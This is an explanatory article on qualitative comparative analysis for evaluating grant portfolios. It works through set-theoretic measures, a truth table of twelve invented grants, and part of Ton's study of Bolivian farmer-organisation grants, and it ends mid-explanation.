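# Qualitative comparative analysis of grant portfolios

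## What the method asks of a set of grants

Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) is a method for comparing a modest number of cases to find which combinations of features go with a particular result. The American sociologist Charles Ragin introduced it in 1987 for comparative social research, and evaluators of public programmes and foreign aid took it up about twenty years later. In a study of a grant portfolio, the cases are usually the individual grants. The outcome is the result to be explained, such as success. The conditions are features of a grant that may help explain the outcome, such as the applicant's prior experience or a local partner.

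Suppose a funder has thirty finished grants, about half of them successful, which differ in size, subject and recipient. One programme officer can read all thirty final reports but can't compare all 435 pairs of grants from memory. Regression, the usual statistical tool, estimates how much each feature adds to the outcome on average while the others stay fixed. It works poorly when features matter only in combination. With five yes-or-no features and every possible interaction among them, a regression has to estimate 32 quantities from only thirty grants.

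Rubinson and Ragin (2025), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, place QCA in this gap. They also warn that it is no substitute for small-sample statistics, and that anyone who wants the separate effect of a single feature should use another method. The shortage of data remains, since five yes-or-no conditions make 32 possible configurations (combinations of conditions present and absent) and thirty grants cannot fill them all. With QCA, the funder asks which configurations always, or nearly always, went with success, rather than estimating average effects.

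### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for an outcome if it is present whenever the outcome is present. If every successful grant in a portfolio went to an applicant with prior experience, experience was necessary for success in that portfolio, even if many experienced applicants failed. A configuration is sufficient if the outcome always follows it. If every grant that paired an experienced applicant with a local partner succeeded, the pair was sufficient, even if other grants succeeded without it. In set terms, the successful grants are a subset of the grants with a necessary condition, and the grants with a sufficient configuration are a subset of the successful grants.

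*Pathways to Change* (Befani, 2016), a guide to QCA for evaluators of development aid, works through six projects that encouraged people to report broken water points by phone or computer. The outcome it examines is whether repairs followed.

| Project | Enough funds | Clear responsibilities | Spare parts | Repairs made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Handpumps, Kenya | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maji Voice, Nairobi | yes | yes | yes | yes |
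| Next Drop, Bangalore | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maji Matone, Tanzania | no | no | yes | yes |
| Human Sensor Web, Zanzibar | no | yes | yes | no |
| M4W, Uganda | no | yes | no | no |

All four successful projects had spare parts, so spare parts count as necessary. They were not sufficient, because the Zanzibar project had them and failed. The three projects with funds, clear responsibilities and spare parts all succeeded, which makes that configuration sufficient. The fourth successful project, in Tanzania, got its repairs done some other way, without funds or clear responsibilities.

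The method rests on three ideas about causes. Conditions work in combination, so money may not help a project that cannot get spare parts. Different combinations can lead to the same outcome (equifinality). The causes of failure are not necessarily the opposite of the causes of success.

If this is right, many conditions that matter will be neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) called a condition INUS when it is an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. His example is a short-circuit that sets a house on fire. The short-circuit caused the fire only because there was flammable material nearby and no well-placed sprinkler, and the house could have caught fire in other ways.

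Befani reads money in the water projects as an INUS condition, since the Zanzibar project matched the three full successes in everything except funds. The reading is plausible, but six cases give it only limited support. No project had funds without the other two conditions, so it is impossible to tell from the table whether money would have been enough by itself. Tanzania and Zanzibar differ only in whether responsibilities were clear, so a mechanical comparison of the two would attribute Tanzania's success to unclear responsibilities.

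Equifinality is easier to see in a larger set. INTRAC's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)* (2017), a briefing from a non-profit that trains civil society organisations, describes a study of twenty completed research projects at the Climate and Development Knowledge Network, an alliance that advises developing countries. The outcome was uptake of the research by policymakers within two years. Eight of the ten projects with some uptake shared five conditions: credible findings, targeted communication, policymakers engaged throughout, explicit demand from them, and a high level of influence on debates. (The last condition is uncomfortably close to the outcome.) The other two projects achieved uptake by different routes. In one, a different team took the research to policymakers in another region, and in the other, the findings were so timely that policymakers picked them up without having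 been involved in the work.

The analysis can also produce too many routes. Pattyn's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* reports on an evaluation of subsidised training in Flemish firms, with 50 cases, eight conditions and 15 successes. The analysis found no single necessary condition and eight sufficient pathways. Unless the pathways overlap, each covers fewer than two successes on average, so the result is close to a list of the successful cases.

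Because of the asymmetry between success and failure, a funder needs to analyse its failed grants separately. Successful grants may all have had an experienced team and a sound plan, for example, while the failures came from a key person leaving halfway through. Befani recommends running both analyses, but adds that the people who commission an evaluation may be unwilling to disclose the less successful cases. Without those cases, a funder has nothing to compare its successes with.

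Every grant in the comparison must have had some chance of success, because analysts can learn nothing from the failure of a grant that had none. Every grant also needs a score for every condition. If one file does not show whether the applicant had experience, the analyst has to drop either that grant or that condition. INTRAC also warns that an early analysis can label slow projects as failures.

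### Crisp and fuzzy sets

QCA treats conditions and outcomes as sets. A case either belongs to a crisp set (1) or does not (0), but it can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the point of greatest ambiguity. INTRAC's briefing gives a simple four-step fuzzy scale of 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1. Rubinson and Ragin regard the crisp set as a special case of the fuzzy set, and generally prefer to keep degrees of membership when the underlying information includes them.

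Calibration rules turn raw information into membership scores, and setting them takes much of the judgement in a QCA. Anyone can look up an applicant's years of experience, but somebody has to decide how many years put an applicant in the set of "experienced applicants". In an example from Rubinson and Ragin, a researcher might place everyone over 79 fully in the set of elderly people and everyone under 60 fully out of it, with partial scores in between. A person outside that set is not necessarily young, and a grant outside the set of successes is likewise not necessarily harmful. The set of harmful grants would need its own thresholds.

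The thresholds should come from knowledge of the subject. Ragin states in *Set Relations in Social Research* (2006) that full membership must not simply mean the highest score observed. The choice of thresholds matters because results can be very sensitive to changes in scoring, a lesson Garcia lists in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2016), a set of slides on the method's use at the Global Environment Facility, a large funder of environmental projects.

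A case's membership in a combination of conditions is its lowest membership in any one of them. If a grant scores 0.9 for experience and 0.3 for having a local partner, it scores 0.3 for the combination.

### Consistency and coverage

Real cases seldom fit a claim of necessity or sufficiency perfectly, so Ragin proposed two measures, both running from 0 to 1. Consistency is how closely the cases fit the claim. Coverage, for a sufficient configuration, is how much of the outcome it accounts for; for a necessary condition it gauges relevance. Write x for a case's membership in the condition or configuration and y for its membership in the outcome, and add up over all cases:

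| Claim | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| x is sufficient for y | Σ min(x, y) ÷ Σ x | Σ min(x, y) ÷ Σ y |
| x is necessary for y | Σ min(x, y) ÷ Σ y | Σ min(x, y) ÷ Σ x |

The numerator always takes the smaller of the two scores for each case, and only the denominators swap. The same ratio can therefore measure either consistency or coverage, so Ragin insists on establishing consistency first, because coverage is meaningless for a relation that does not hold.

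With crisp sets, consistency and coverage are proportions. The smaller of a case's two scores is 1 only when the case has both the condition and the outcome, so the sums are counts. Consistency of sufficiency is the share of successes among cases with the configuration, and coverage is the share of all successes that had the configuration. In the water projects, the full configuration has a consistency of 3/3, or 1, and a coverage of 3/4, or 0.75. Spare parts, as a necessary condition, have a consistency of 4/4 and a coverage of 4/5.

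With fuzzy scores, a near miss lowers consistency only slightly. Ragin gives invented data on twelve countries whose memberships in a condition add up to 4.7. No country's condition score exceeds its outcome score, so consistency is 1. He then raises one country's condition score from 0.7 to 1.0, just above its outcome score of 0.9, and consistency falls to 4.9/5.0, or 0.98. If that country's outcome score had been 0.3, consistency would have been 4.3/5.0, or 0.86.

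Consistency and coverage often trade off, because a narrow enough description will fit its few cases perfectly. In another of Ragin's invented tables, 1,474 of 1,529 highly educated people avoid poverty, a consistency of 0.964. They make up 0.326 of everyone who avoids poverty, which is the coverage. When Ragin shrinks the educated group to 152 people, of whom 147 avoid poverty, consistency is almost unchanged at 0.967, but coverage falls to 0.0325.

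Ragin considers a claim of sufficiency hard to defend if its consistency is below 0.75. Pattyn gives 0.9 as the usual threshold for necessity, says that values around 0.75 are common for sufficiency, and prefers coverage of at least 0.60. These thresholds are conventions, and she notes that they vary with a study's design.

A consistency score doesn't reflect the number of cases behind it. Ragin finds 17 successes out of 20 more convincing than three out of three, even though 17 out of 20 scores 0.85 rather than 1. If the true rate of success were 0.65, three cases would all succeed by chance 27% of the time. The perfect score in the water projects is based on three cases. Four of the six projects succeeded, so three picked at random would all be successes one time in five.

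A high success rate across the portfolio can also make irrelevant conditions look sufficient or necessary, and funders who judge their own grants generously should expect this. If 27 of 30 grants succeeded, any condition unrelated to success has an expected consistency of 0.9 as a sufficient condition. Ragin uses coverage to expose trivial necessary conditions. For example, almost all heroin addicts in the United States once drank milk, but milk drinkers so outnumber addicts that the coverage is tiny. Coverage doesn't expose such conditions when nearly every grant succeeds. If all 30 grantees filed a budget, filing a budget is a perfectly consistent necessary condition for success, with a coverage of 0.9. Ragin does warn that skewed membership scores can produce apparent support for a claim.

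Even good scores on both measures only describe the cases. Rubinson and Ragin say that QCA cannot show why a combination goes with an outcome, and that researchers can interpret the results causally only by going back to the individual cases.

### Where the method came from, and for how many cases

Ragin set out QCA in *The Comparative Method* (1987), which covered only crisp sets. He added fuzzy sets in *Fuzzy-Set Social Science* (2000), and developed calibration and the contrast with conventional statistics in *Redesigning Social Inquiry* (2008). *The origins, development, and application of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Marx, Rihoux and Ragin, 2013) describes the aim as combining some of the strengths of qualitative and quantitative research. Minimisation, the procedure that reduces a list of configurations to simpler expressions, parallels one that engineers use to simplify switching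 circuits. By September 2025, the bibliography kept by COMPASSS, the network of QCA researchers, listed almost 2,500 publications on QCA and related methods.

Evaluators were late to adopt QCA. Befani tried it on a set of World Bank evaluations in 2004, as an intern, but nothing followed. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis as a Method for Evaluating Complex Cases* (2016), Gerrits and Verweij searched nineteen evaluation journals and found nineteen articles that mentioned the method. The earliest, by Balthasar, appeared in 2006 and covers ten cases. *Realistic Evaluation and QCA*, by Befani, Ledermann and Sager, followed in 2007 and covers fifteen cases. Thirteen of the nineteen articles appeared from 2012 onwards. Only seven of the nineteen applied QCA to data, on sets of eight to thirty cases.

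By convention, QCA is used for about 10 to 50 cases. Rubinson and Ragin justify this range by what a researcher can keep in mind and what statistics can handle. BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative comparative analysis*, an online guide for evaluators, gives a range of 5 to 50, and Garcia gives 5 to 30. Befani puts the workable minimum at three to five cases, while INTRAC reports that ten is a common practical minimum, though opinions vary. Ragin and Rihoux (2004) saw no procedural limit on the number of cases. None of these figures is a measured error rate, and the number of cases means little without the number of conditions. BetterEvaluation cites a survey of published studies in which the median was 22 cases and six conditions. Six yes-or-no conditions make 64 configurations, so a study of that size leaves at least 42 of them without a case.

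## A worked example with twelve invented grants

With only a few conditions, an analyst can do a QCA by hand and see exactly where the assumptions come in. The twelve grants in this example are invented. So is the funder, who has graded each finished grant as a success or a failure and recorded three yes-or-no conditions:

- **T**: the grantee had done this kind of work before.
- **M**: the grantee had an experienced mentor.
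- **F**: the grantee got fast feedback on whether the work was succeeding.

All the sets are crisp.

### The truth table

A truth table has one row for every possible configuration, and three yes-or-no conditions make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows. The digits in each row's label stand for T, M and F in that order, so 110 means a grantee with experience and a mentor but no fast feedback.

| Row (TMF) | Configuration | Grants | Successes | Consistency with success |
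|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | experience and mentor | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 011 | mentor and fast feedback | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | experience only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | mentor only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 000 | none of the three | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | all three | 0 | ? | ? |
| 101 | experience and fast feedback | 0 | ? | ? |
| 001 | fast feedback only | 0 | ? | ? |

Analysts treat a row as sufficient for success if its consistency, here the share of its grants that succeeded, reaches a threshold, usually 0.75 to 0.8. In larger studies they may also ignore rows with very few cases, and Befani recommends disclosing both thresholds, because different choices produce different truth tables. Here the choice makes no difference. Every occupied row has at least two grants and a consistency of exactly 1 or 0. (Real portfolios are seldom this tidy, and the odds of getting such a table by luck come up later, with the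 tests on random data.)

The three rows without grants are logical remainders. Legewie (2013), in *An Introduction to Applied Data Analysis with Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)*, writes that almost all social research has such gaps and advises analysts to ask why each row is empty. In his example, a study of school performance has an empty row for pupils who get emotional support from their parents but have no trusting relationship with them. Such families may not exist, or the two conditions may be so similar that the analyst should merge them.

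The funder should ask the same about rows 101 and 001, which would hold grants with fast feedback and no mentor. These rows may be empty because the mentors are the people who give the feedback, or they may be empty by chance. If three of the twelve grants had been picked at random to receive fast feedback, all three would have been among the eight mentored grants about one time in four.

### Necessity

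Analysts usually test for necessary conditions before they look for sufficient configurations. All six successful grants had a mentor, so M's consistency as a necessary condition is 6/6, or 1. Six of the eight grants with a mentor succeeded, so its coverage is 6/8, or 0.75. M passes the usual consistency threshold of 0.9 and Legewie's minimum of 0.5 for coverage. T and F each appear in only three of the six successes.

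Befani also looks for either-or requirements. Every successful grant had experience or fast feedback, so "T or F" is necessary as well, again with a coverage of 6/8. An either-or requirement deserves less weight than a single necessary condition because each alternative the analyst adds makes it easier to satisfy.

### Minimising the success rows

In the usual notation, `*` means "and", `+` means "or" and `~` means "not". The two success rows are therefore `T*M*~F` and `~T*M*F`.

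QCA programs traditionally shorten such a list with the Quine-McCluskey procedure, which compares configurations in pairs. If two configurations have the same outcome and differ in exactly one condition, that condition made no difference in that setting, so the procedure replaces the pair with a single expression that omits it. It repeats this until no more pairs can be combined. A second stage then picks the fewest remaining expressions that together cover every observed success row.

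Baumgartner, in *Parsimony and Causality*, traces the strict requirement of exactly one difference to the procedure's original purpose, which was to shorten logical formulas without changing their meaning. In a table with empty rows, many conditions have no partner row to cancel against, so the result depends on what the analyst assumes about the empty rows.

**Complex solution.** Here the analyst assumes nothing about the empty rows. Rows 110 and 011 differ in both T and F, so they cannot combine, and the solution is just the two rows:

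`T*M*~F + ~T*M*F`

Taken literally, this means that mentored grants succeed when the grantee has either experience or fast feedback, but not both. No grant had both, so there is no evidence that the two interfere with each other, as the literal reading suggests.

**Intermediate solution.** Here the analyst first states a direction for each condition. Suppose the funder expects experience, mentors and fast feedback each to help. Row 111 is then an observed success with one more helpful feature, so it is reasonable to assume that such a grant would succeed. Ragin and Sonnett (2005) called this kind of assumption an easy counterfactual. With row 111 filled in, two pairs match:

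- 110 and 111 differ only in F, which leaves `T*M`.
- 011 and 111 differ only in T, which leaves `M*F`.

The solution is `T*M + M*F`, meaning a mentor together with either experience or fast feedback. It excludes rows 101 and 001, because including them would require the analyst to assume that a successful kind of grant would still succeed without its mentor. That is a difficult counterfactual, since the funder expects mentors to help.

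For the **parsimonious solution**, the program may assume any outcome for an empty row if that makes the answer shorter. Here it assumes that all three empty rows would succeed. Rows 111 and 101 then combine into `T*F`, and rows 011 and 001 combine into `~T*F`. Those two expressions differ only in T, so they reduce to `F`. Row 110 still combines with 111 to give `T*M`. No other expression of that length covers row 110, and nothing shorter than `F` covers row 011, so the solution is `F + T*M`.

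| Solution | Formula for success | Empty rows assumed to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | `T*M*~F + ~T*M*F` | none |
| Intermediate | `T*M + M*F` | 111 |
| Parsimonious | `F + T*M` | 111, 101, 001 |

All three formulas fit the twelve grants perfectly, with a consistency and coverage of 1, so the funder can't use measures of fit to choose between them. The formulas differ only in what they imply about grants that nobody made.

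The parsimonious solution goes furthest beyond the data. Treating `F` as a sufficient condition implies that a grant with fast feedback will succeed even without a mentor. That combination is untested, because all three grants with fast feedback had mentors. All four grants without mentors failed, and the claim also conflicts with the earlier finding that a mentor is necessary.

Befani distinguishes two meanings of "sufficient". F is sufficient in the looser sense that no grant with fast feedback failed. Minimisation requires the stricter sense, in which every row with fast feedback has to be a success row, but three of those four rows are empty.

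### The failures

The funder's six failures need their own analysis. They occupy rows 100, 010 and 000. Rows 100 and 000 differ only in T, which leaves `~M*~F`, and rows 010 and 000 differ only in M, which leaves `~T*~F`. The complex solution for failure is therefore:

`~M*~F + ~T*~F`

A grant without fast feedback failed if it also lacked a mentor or an experienced grantee. The intermediate solution is the same. To shorten it, the analyst would have to assume that unmentored grants fail even when they have fast feedback, which is a difficult counterfactual for someone who expects feedback to help.

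For the parsimonious solution, the program makes that assumption anyway. If rows 101 and 001 fail, then all four unmentored rows fail, and `~M*~F` shrinks to `~M`. The result is:

`~M + ~T*~F`

The program treats rows 101 and 001 as if they would succeed in the success analysis and as if they would fail in this one. A funder who used both parsimonious solutions would therefore predict that an unmentored applicant with fast feedback will succeed because of the feedback, and also that the same applicant will fail because they have no mentor. The program doesn't detect this conflict because it runs the two analyses separately and searches for the shortest formula each time.

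The ambiguity comes from the grants themselves, which fit two simple generalisations equally well. One is that grants without a mentor fail (four out of four), and the other is that grants with fast feedback succeed (three out of three). These give opposite predictions for a grant with fast feedback but no mentor, and none of the twelve grants is of that kind.

This can happen with real data too. Befani works through an evaluation of budget support in 14 African countries, where the outcome was a rise in girls' enrolment in primary school. It has four conditions: gender indicators in the main planning document, gender working groups, high aid for primary education, and free primary education. The countries fill nine of the sixteen rows. One path in the parsimonious solution for success is gender indicators with low aid. One path in the intermediate solution for failure is free education without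 working groups. A country with gender indicators, low aid, free education and no working groups would fit both paths, and there was no such country in the evaluation. (The success path turns out to be dispensable. It covers only Ghana and Senegal, which the path through working groups covers as well.)

Analysts prevent such conflicts by restricting the empty rows that the program can use. *Intermediate solutions in QCA analysis using R*, a programming tutorial, covers three procedures for this. One of them is the Enhanced Standard Analysis of Schneider and Wagemann, in which the analyst rules out three kinds of assumption before minimising:

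- assumptions that the same empty row would both succeed and fail;
- assumptions that contradict a necessary condition already found;
- assumptions about configurations that cannot exist.

In the invented portfolio, the ban on contradictory assumptions removes rows 101 and 001 from both analyses. The parsimonious solutions then become `T*M + M*F` for success and `~M*~F + ~T*~F` for failure, the same as the intermediate ones. The second rule would give the same success formula, because M is necessary.

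Befani warns that negating a success formula instead of analysing failure separately often fails after minimisation when some rows are empty. Here, negating `T*M + M*F` gives `~M + ~T*~F`, which is the parsimonious solution for failure and reintroduces the assumption about unmentored grants.

### Regrading one grant

Suppose a second reader goes through the files and regrades one of the three grants in row 011 as a failure. The row now holds two successes and one failure, which makes it a contradictory row. (Baumgartner finds the term misleading, because there is no logical contradiction. The configuration is just not sufficient for either outcome.)

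The consistency of row 011 falls to 2/3, or 0.67, below the usual thresholds of 0.75 to 0.8, so only row 110 still counts as a success row. The complex solution becomes `T*M*~F`, the intermediate and parsimonious solutions both become `T*M`, and the path through fast feedback disappears. `T*M` covers three of the five remaining successes but does not explain the other two, both by mentored first-time grantees with fast feedback.

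One changed grade matters this much because the row is so small. With three grants, a row's consistency can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so a threshold of either 0.75 or 0.8 requires all three to succeed. A row of four with one failure passes at 0.75 but not at 0.8. A row needs at least five grants to pass both thresholds with one failure.

The *TASO Qualitative Comparative Analysis briefing*, a guide for evaluators, describes contradictory rows as a normal part of QCA and advises going back to the cases and the theory to resolve them. There are several ways to handle one:

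- **Recheck the files.** The new grade may be wrong, or the original grades may have been too generous. Legewie recommends a closer look at the deviating cases in any row with high but imperfect consistency, in case the analyst has overlooked something.
- **Add a condition that separates the cases.** F already does this in the original table. Without it, all five mentored first-time grantees would share one row, with three successes and two failures. But a fourth condition would double the table to 16 rows, and twelve grants must leave at least four of those empty.
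- **Recalibrate a condition.** Perhaps the regraded grant got its feedback after ten weeks and the other two got theirs after two. A stricter definition of "fast" would move it to row 010, where the other grants also failed. Befani gives a real example from 30 protected areas. Illegal activity declined in 27 of the 28 areas where projects had provided information to communities. In the exception, the information had reached only one community, so she suggests a higher threshold for counting information as provided, if no successful area had reached so few people.
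- **Lower the consistency threshold.** At 0.65 the path through fast feedback survives, but the evidence for it is two successes out of three.
- **Leave the row out.** The solution then covers fewer of the successes.

Adding a condition and recalibrating are both open to abuse. A grant file records dozens of facts, and at least one will nearly always separate a single failure from two successes. The funder needs to justify the change with a reason that would have made sense before anyone knew the outcomes, and has to apply the new rule to all twelve grants.

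Row 011 is no longer consistent enough to count as a success row, but it isn't a failure row either, since only one of its three grants failed. If the analyst codes it as a failure, the parsimonious solution for failure becomes `~T + ~M`, which implies that every first-time grantee fails, although two first-time grantees succeeded.

### Which solution to interpret

Methodologists disagree about which of the three solutions an analyst should interpret causally. Baumgartner argues that only the parsimonious one qualifies. In his view, QCA searches for difference-makers, and something is a cause only if its presence or absence changes the outcome in some circumstances. A sufficient configuration can also contain conditions that make no difference. Suppose that high national income, strong left-wing parties and a small foreign population are together sufficient for a high level of education.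 Those three conditions plus a blond prime minister are then also sufficient, even though the prime minister's hair colour has no effect on education. An analyst therefore has to remove every redundant element before interpreting the formula causally.

The invented grants fit this argument well. Three comparisons in the truth table change one condition and also change the outcome:

| Condition | Succeeded | Failed |
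|---|---|---|
| Mentor (M) | 110 | 100 |
| Experience (T) | 110 | 010 |
| Fast feedback (F) | 011 | 010 |

Each element of `F + T*M` is supported by one of these comparisons, but the M in `M*F` is not. The mentor made a difference for experienced grantees without fast feedback, but there is no comparison of mentored and unmentored grants that had fast feedback. The absences in the complex solution, `~F` and `~T`, also lack this support.

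Baumgartner also builds an artificial dataset from a known causal structure, in which a high level of education has exactly two causes. The parsimonious solution recovers both. The complex and intermediate solutions also include strong unions and strong left-wing parties, which had no effect on education in that structure. This is a single constructed case, but larger simulations, covered later, compare the solution types more systematically.

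Baumgartner acknowledges that the program had to assume outcomes for six empty rows to reach the right answer, and that five of those rows were impossible under the structure he had built. In a starker example he takes from Schneider and Wagemann, a study of how sex, pregnancy and the contraceptive pill affect thrombosis, the program may have to assume an outcome for pregnant men. He accepts that nobody should base a causal claim on an impossible case, but he attributes the problem to the Quine-McCluskey procedure. He proposes a different method, Coincidence Analysis, which tests each condition by deleting it and searching the table for a counterexample. For `M*F`, it would delete M and look for a failed grant with fast feedback. There isn't one, so M is redundant, and the method arrives at `F + T*M` without assuming an outcome for any empty row.

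Adrian Duşa, who develops the QCA package for the statistical software R, disputes that this avoids the problem. In *QCA extensions*, a chapter of his book on the package, he argues that Coincidence Analysis uses the empty rows implicitly. Modern QCA programs can also find the parsimonious solution by searching for expressions that cover no observed failure, and their answers match those of the older procedure. He ran both QCA and Coincidence Analysis on example data from the Coincidence Analysis software and got the same formulas. His objection seems right for a funder, because "fast feedback is sufficient" applies to unmentored grants no matter how the program reached it.

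Other methodologists put more weight on whether the assumptions are believable. Legewie follows Ragin in recommending the intermediate solution, provided the analyst has good grounds for each expected direction. He objects that the parsimonious solution fills the empty rows without regard to theory, while the complex solution is often barely shorter than the truth table. Befani prefers the complex solution in most of her work because it leaves her no assumptions to defend. If it is too complicated to interpret, she suggests choosing a few empty rows by hand and justifying each one. She finds the parsimonious solution almost always uninformative with more than five or six conditions. With nine conditions, for example, the table has 512 rows, so even if a study fills 35 of them, the program can assume either outcome for the other 93%.

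*Choosing a qualitative comparative analysis solution in multi-method impact evaluation* (Krupnik and Koniewski, 2022) describes the dispute as a choice between two errors. Those who favour the parsimonious solution mainly want to avoid including a condition that makes no difference, while the other side mainly wants to avoid leaving out one that does. If the funder wrongly relies on `F + T*M`, it will stop paying for mentors wherever feedback is fast, and those grants will fail. If it wrongly relies on `T*M + M*F`, it will keep paying for mentors who add nothing.

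Krupnik and Koniewski want evaluators to choose a camp before the analysis, based on how they will use the findings, what the analysis is for, and whether they accept the strict theory of causation behind Baumgartner's argument. They expect evaluators to choose the second camp almost always, and so usually a complex or intermediate solution, partly because applied research rarely has data good enough for that theory.

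With so few grants, the intermediate solution looks like the safer basis for a decision. All four unmentored grants failed, and a failed grant probably costs more than an unnecessary mentor. This argument would weaken if mentors were scarce or expensive.

The funder could also fill an empty row, such as 001, by making a grant to a first-time grantee with fast feedback and no mentor. If the grant fails, that rules out the assumption that fast feedback is enough, and the parsimonious solution becomes `T*M + M*F`. If it succeeds, the same grant with an experienced grantee becomes an easy counterfactual, and the intermediate solution becomes `F + T*M`. The parsimonious and intermediate solutions would agree in either case. A single grant can succeed or fail by luck, so a careful funder would want several.

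## Twenty-six grants to farmer organisations in Bolivia

A real portfolio comes with interview notes, accounts and arguments about which grants worked, rather than the clean yes-or-no answers of the twelve invented grants. *Using Qualitative Comparative Analysis to Explore Outcome Patterns of Grant Support* (Ton, 2015) analyses grants from FONDOECAS, a Bolivian fund that gave farmer organisations about $10,000 each to invest in processing or selling their products collectively. Ton published his scores for all 26 organisations in the analysis, so readers can recalculate most of his results.

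### The fund's question

FONDOECAS started in 2006 and had made 130 grants by 2010, when Bolivia had about 400 eligible organisations. An outside evaluator then suggested that the fund concentrate on smaller, less developed organisations and offer loans alongside its grants. The larger organisations did not want to lose the money. Leaders of CIOEC, one of the two national associations that ran the fund, also preferred groups that had already shown they could run a business. The managers needed to know which kinds of organisation to support, and whether that depended on what they wanted a grant to achieve.

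Ton (2016), in *Contribution analysis of a Bolivian innovation grant fund*, explains why he could not answer this with a conventional evaluation. Choosing recipients by lottery would have damaged the fund's legitimacy. He also could not compare organisations that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one, because most rejected applications had failed over incomplete or incorrect paperwork, and the few rejected for quality were approved on a later attempt. Sales varied so much between organisations that even a survey of all 200 CIOEC members would not have detected any plausible effect.

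Starting in 2010, he followed 30 grantees and 20 organisations without grants. Some of those without grants later won them, and others closed or turned out not to be farmer businesses. By the end of 2013 he had usable information on 26 grantees and only five organisations without a grant. The QCA covers just the 26 grantees, so it compares successful grants with unsuccessful ones and cannot show how the organisations would have done without the money.

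Ton discloses that he worked for CIOEC until 2004 and helped to design the fund in 2005. His knowledge of the organisations shaped many of the scores. The results are mostly unflattering to the fund, so any bias in its favour is hard to see.

### Conditions and outcomes

With only 26 cases, Ton limited himself to four conditions at first:

| Condition | Meaning | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | buys its raw material from members, not on the open market | type of business |
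| Organisational strength | has ways to handle the usual conflicts between the group and its members | interviews in 2011 |
| Strong sales | high group sales, in total and per member | 2010 figures |
| Large scale | many members and large assets | 2010 figures |

He meant these as starting conditions, which the fund could check before awarding a grant, but they don't always predate the grant. APROQUIRC, a quinoa organisation, spent its grant on two silos in 2007, so its strong sales in 2010 could partly be a result of the grant.

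The study has three outcomes: better market access for members' products, stronger organisational capacities, and more income to pay the organisation's running costs. For each organisation, Ton asked whether the outcome would have happened without the grant. Comparing sales before and after could not answer this, because quinoa prices more than doubled during the study and most grants went into a small new activity beside a much larger existing business. Ton and Lithzy Flores, who conducted all the 2013 interviews, graded the cases separately and then settled their differences. The final grades are crisp, while most of the conditions are fuzzy.

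### Turning interviews into membership scores

The fuzzy score for organisational strength condenses a detailed calculation. In his doctoral thesis, *Measuring Tensions and Intentions*, Ton (2015) bases it on five conflicts that are common when farmers sell together: quality control, working capital, members selling to other buyers, delegation of marketing tasks, and the political ambitions of leaders. A conflict scores 3 points if it comes up, 2 if it hardly comes up and 0 if it never does. The interviewer multiplies this by 3 if the organisation has resolved the conflict, by 2 if it is still looking for a solution, and by 1 if it has no need of one. The five products add up to at most 45.

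An organisation therefore scores nothing for a conflict it never has, so a low total can mean either poor rules or few conflicts. ARAO, an organisation of weavers, scored only 12 in 2011 because it never faced three of the five conflicts.

To convert totals into fuzzy scores, Ton used Ragin's direct method. The researcher chooses three raw scores as anchors: one for an organisation clearly outside the set, one for the crossover, where membership is 0.5, and one for an organisation clearly inside. Each case's distance from the crossover is then rescaled so that the outer anchors have log-odds (the natural logarithm of membership divided by non-membership) of about −3 and 3. Huang's (2010) implementation in the statistical software R sets the outer memberships at 0.047 and 0.953, which correspond almost exactly to those log-odds.

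Ton's published scores fit anchors of 20, 25 and 30. For an organisation with a total of 27, the calculation is:

`log-odds = 3 × (27 − 25) ÷ (30 − 25) = 1.2`

`membership = e^1.2 ÷ (1 + e^1.2) = 3.32 ÷ 4.32 = 0.77`

The same calculation gives 0.35 for a total of 24. This doesn't match Ton's explanation of the anchors, in which he gives CEPLACH, a women's dairy group with a total of 24, as the crossover case. With a crossover of 24, CEPLACH would score 0.50 and an organisation with 27 would score 0.82. Only CEPLACH's place in the truth table depends on which crossover is used.

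*A Handout for Getting Calibration Right* (Rutten, 2025) calls calibration the most decisive analytical decision in QCA, because the method examines whether being above or below a threshold makes a difference. Four of the Bolivian organisations had totals of exactly 27. If an interviewer had marked one of their resolved conflicts as "hardly comes up" instead of "comes up", the total would have dropped to 24 and the organisation would have fallen on the weak side of the threshold.

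Errors of this size did occur. When Ton went back to the interview reports for twelve organisations, he found no support for six of the 60 changes recorded between 2011 and 2013. An interviewer had given ORLIPA, a meat processor, full marks for quality control after training in animal husbandry, although it had no quality control procedures for processing meat. If ORLIPA had scored zero for quality control in 2011, as it did in 2013, its 2011 total would have been 23 instead of 32, and its membership 0.23 instead of 0.99. Ton argues that slightly different anchors would hardly change the truth table, since few scores lie near the crossover. He is probably right, but a mistake in the raw scores can be much larger than a slight shift in an anchor.

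### Market access

Four conditions make 16 rows, and the 26 organisations occupy eleven of them. Six of those rows hold a single organisation.

| Row | Strong organisation | Strong sales | Large scale | Sourcing | Cases | Market access | Capacities | Running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
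| 6 | yes | no | yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | yes | no | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | yes | no | no | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | no | yes | yes | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | no | yes | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | no | yes | no | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | no | no | no | yes | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | no | no | no | no | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last three columns count successes. Only five of the 26 grants improved market access, and only row 9 was consistent with success. The two organisations in that row, ARAO and APROQUIRC, had strong sales, a large scale and members who supplied the raw material, but scored low on organisational strength.

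Both succeeded, yet the row's consistency is not 1, because organisations that mainly belong to other rows can still be partial members of this one. Membership is again the lowest of the four scores, with strength reversed (1 minus the score):

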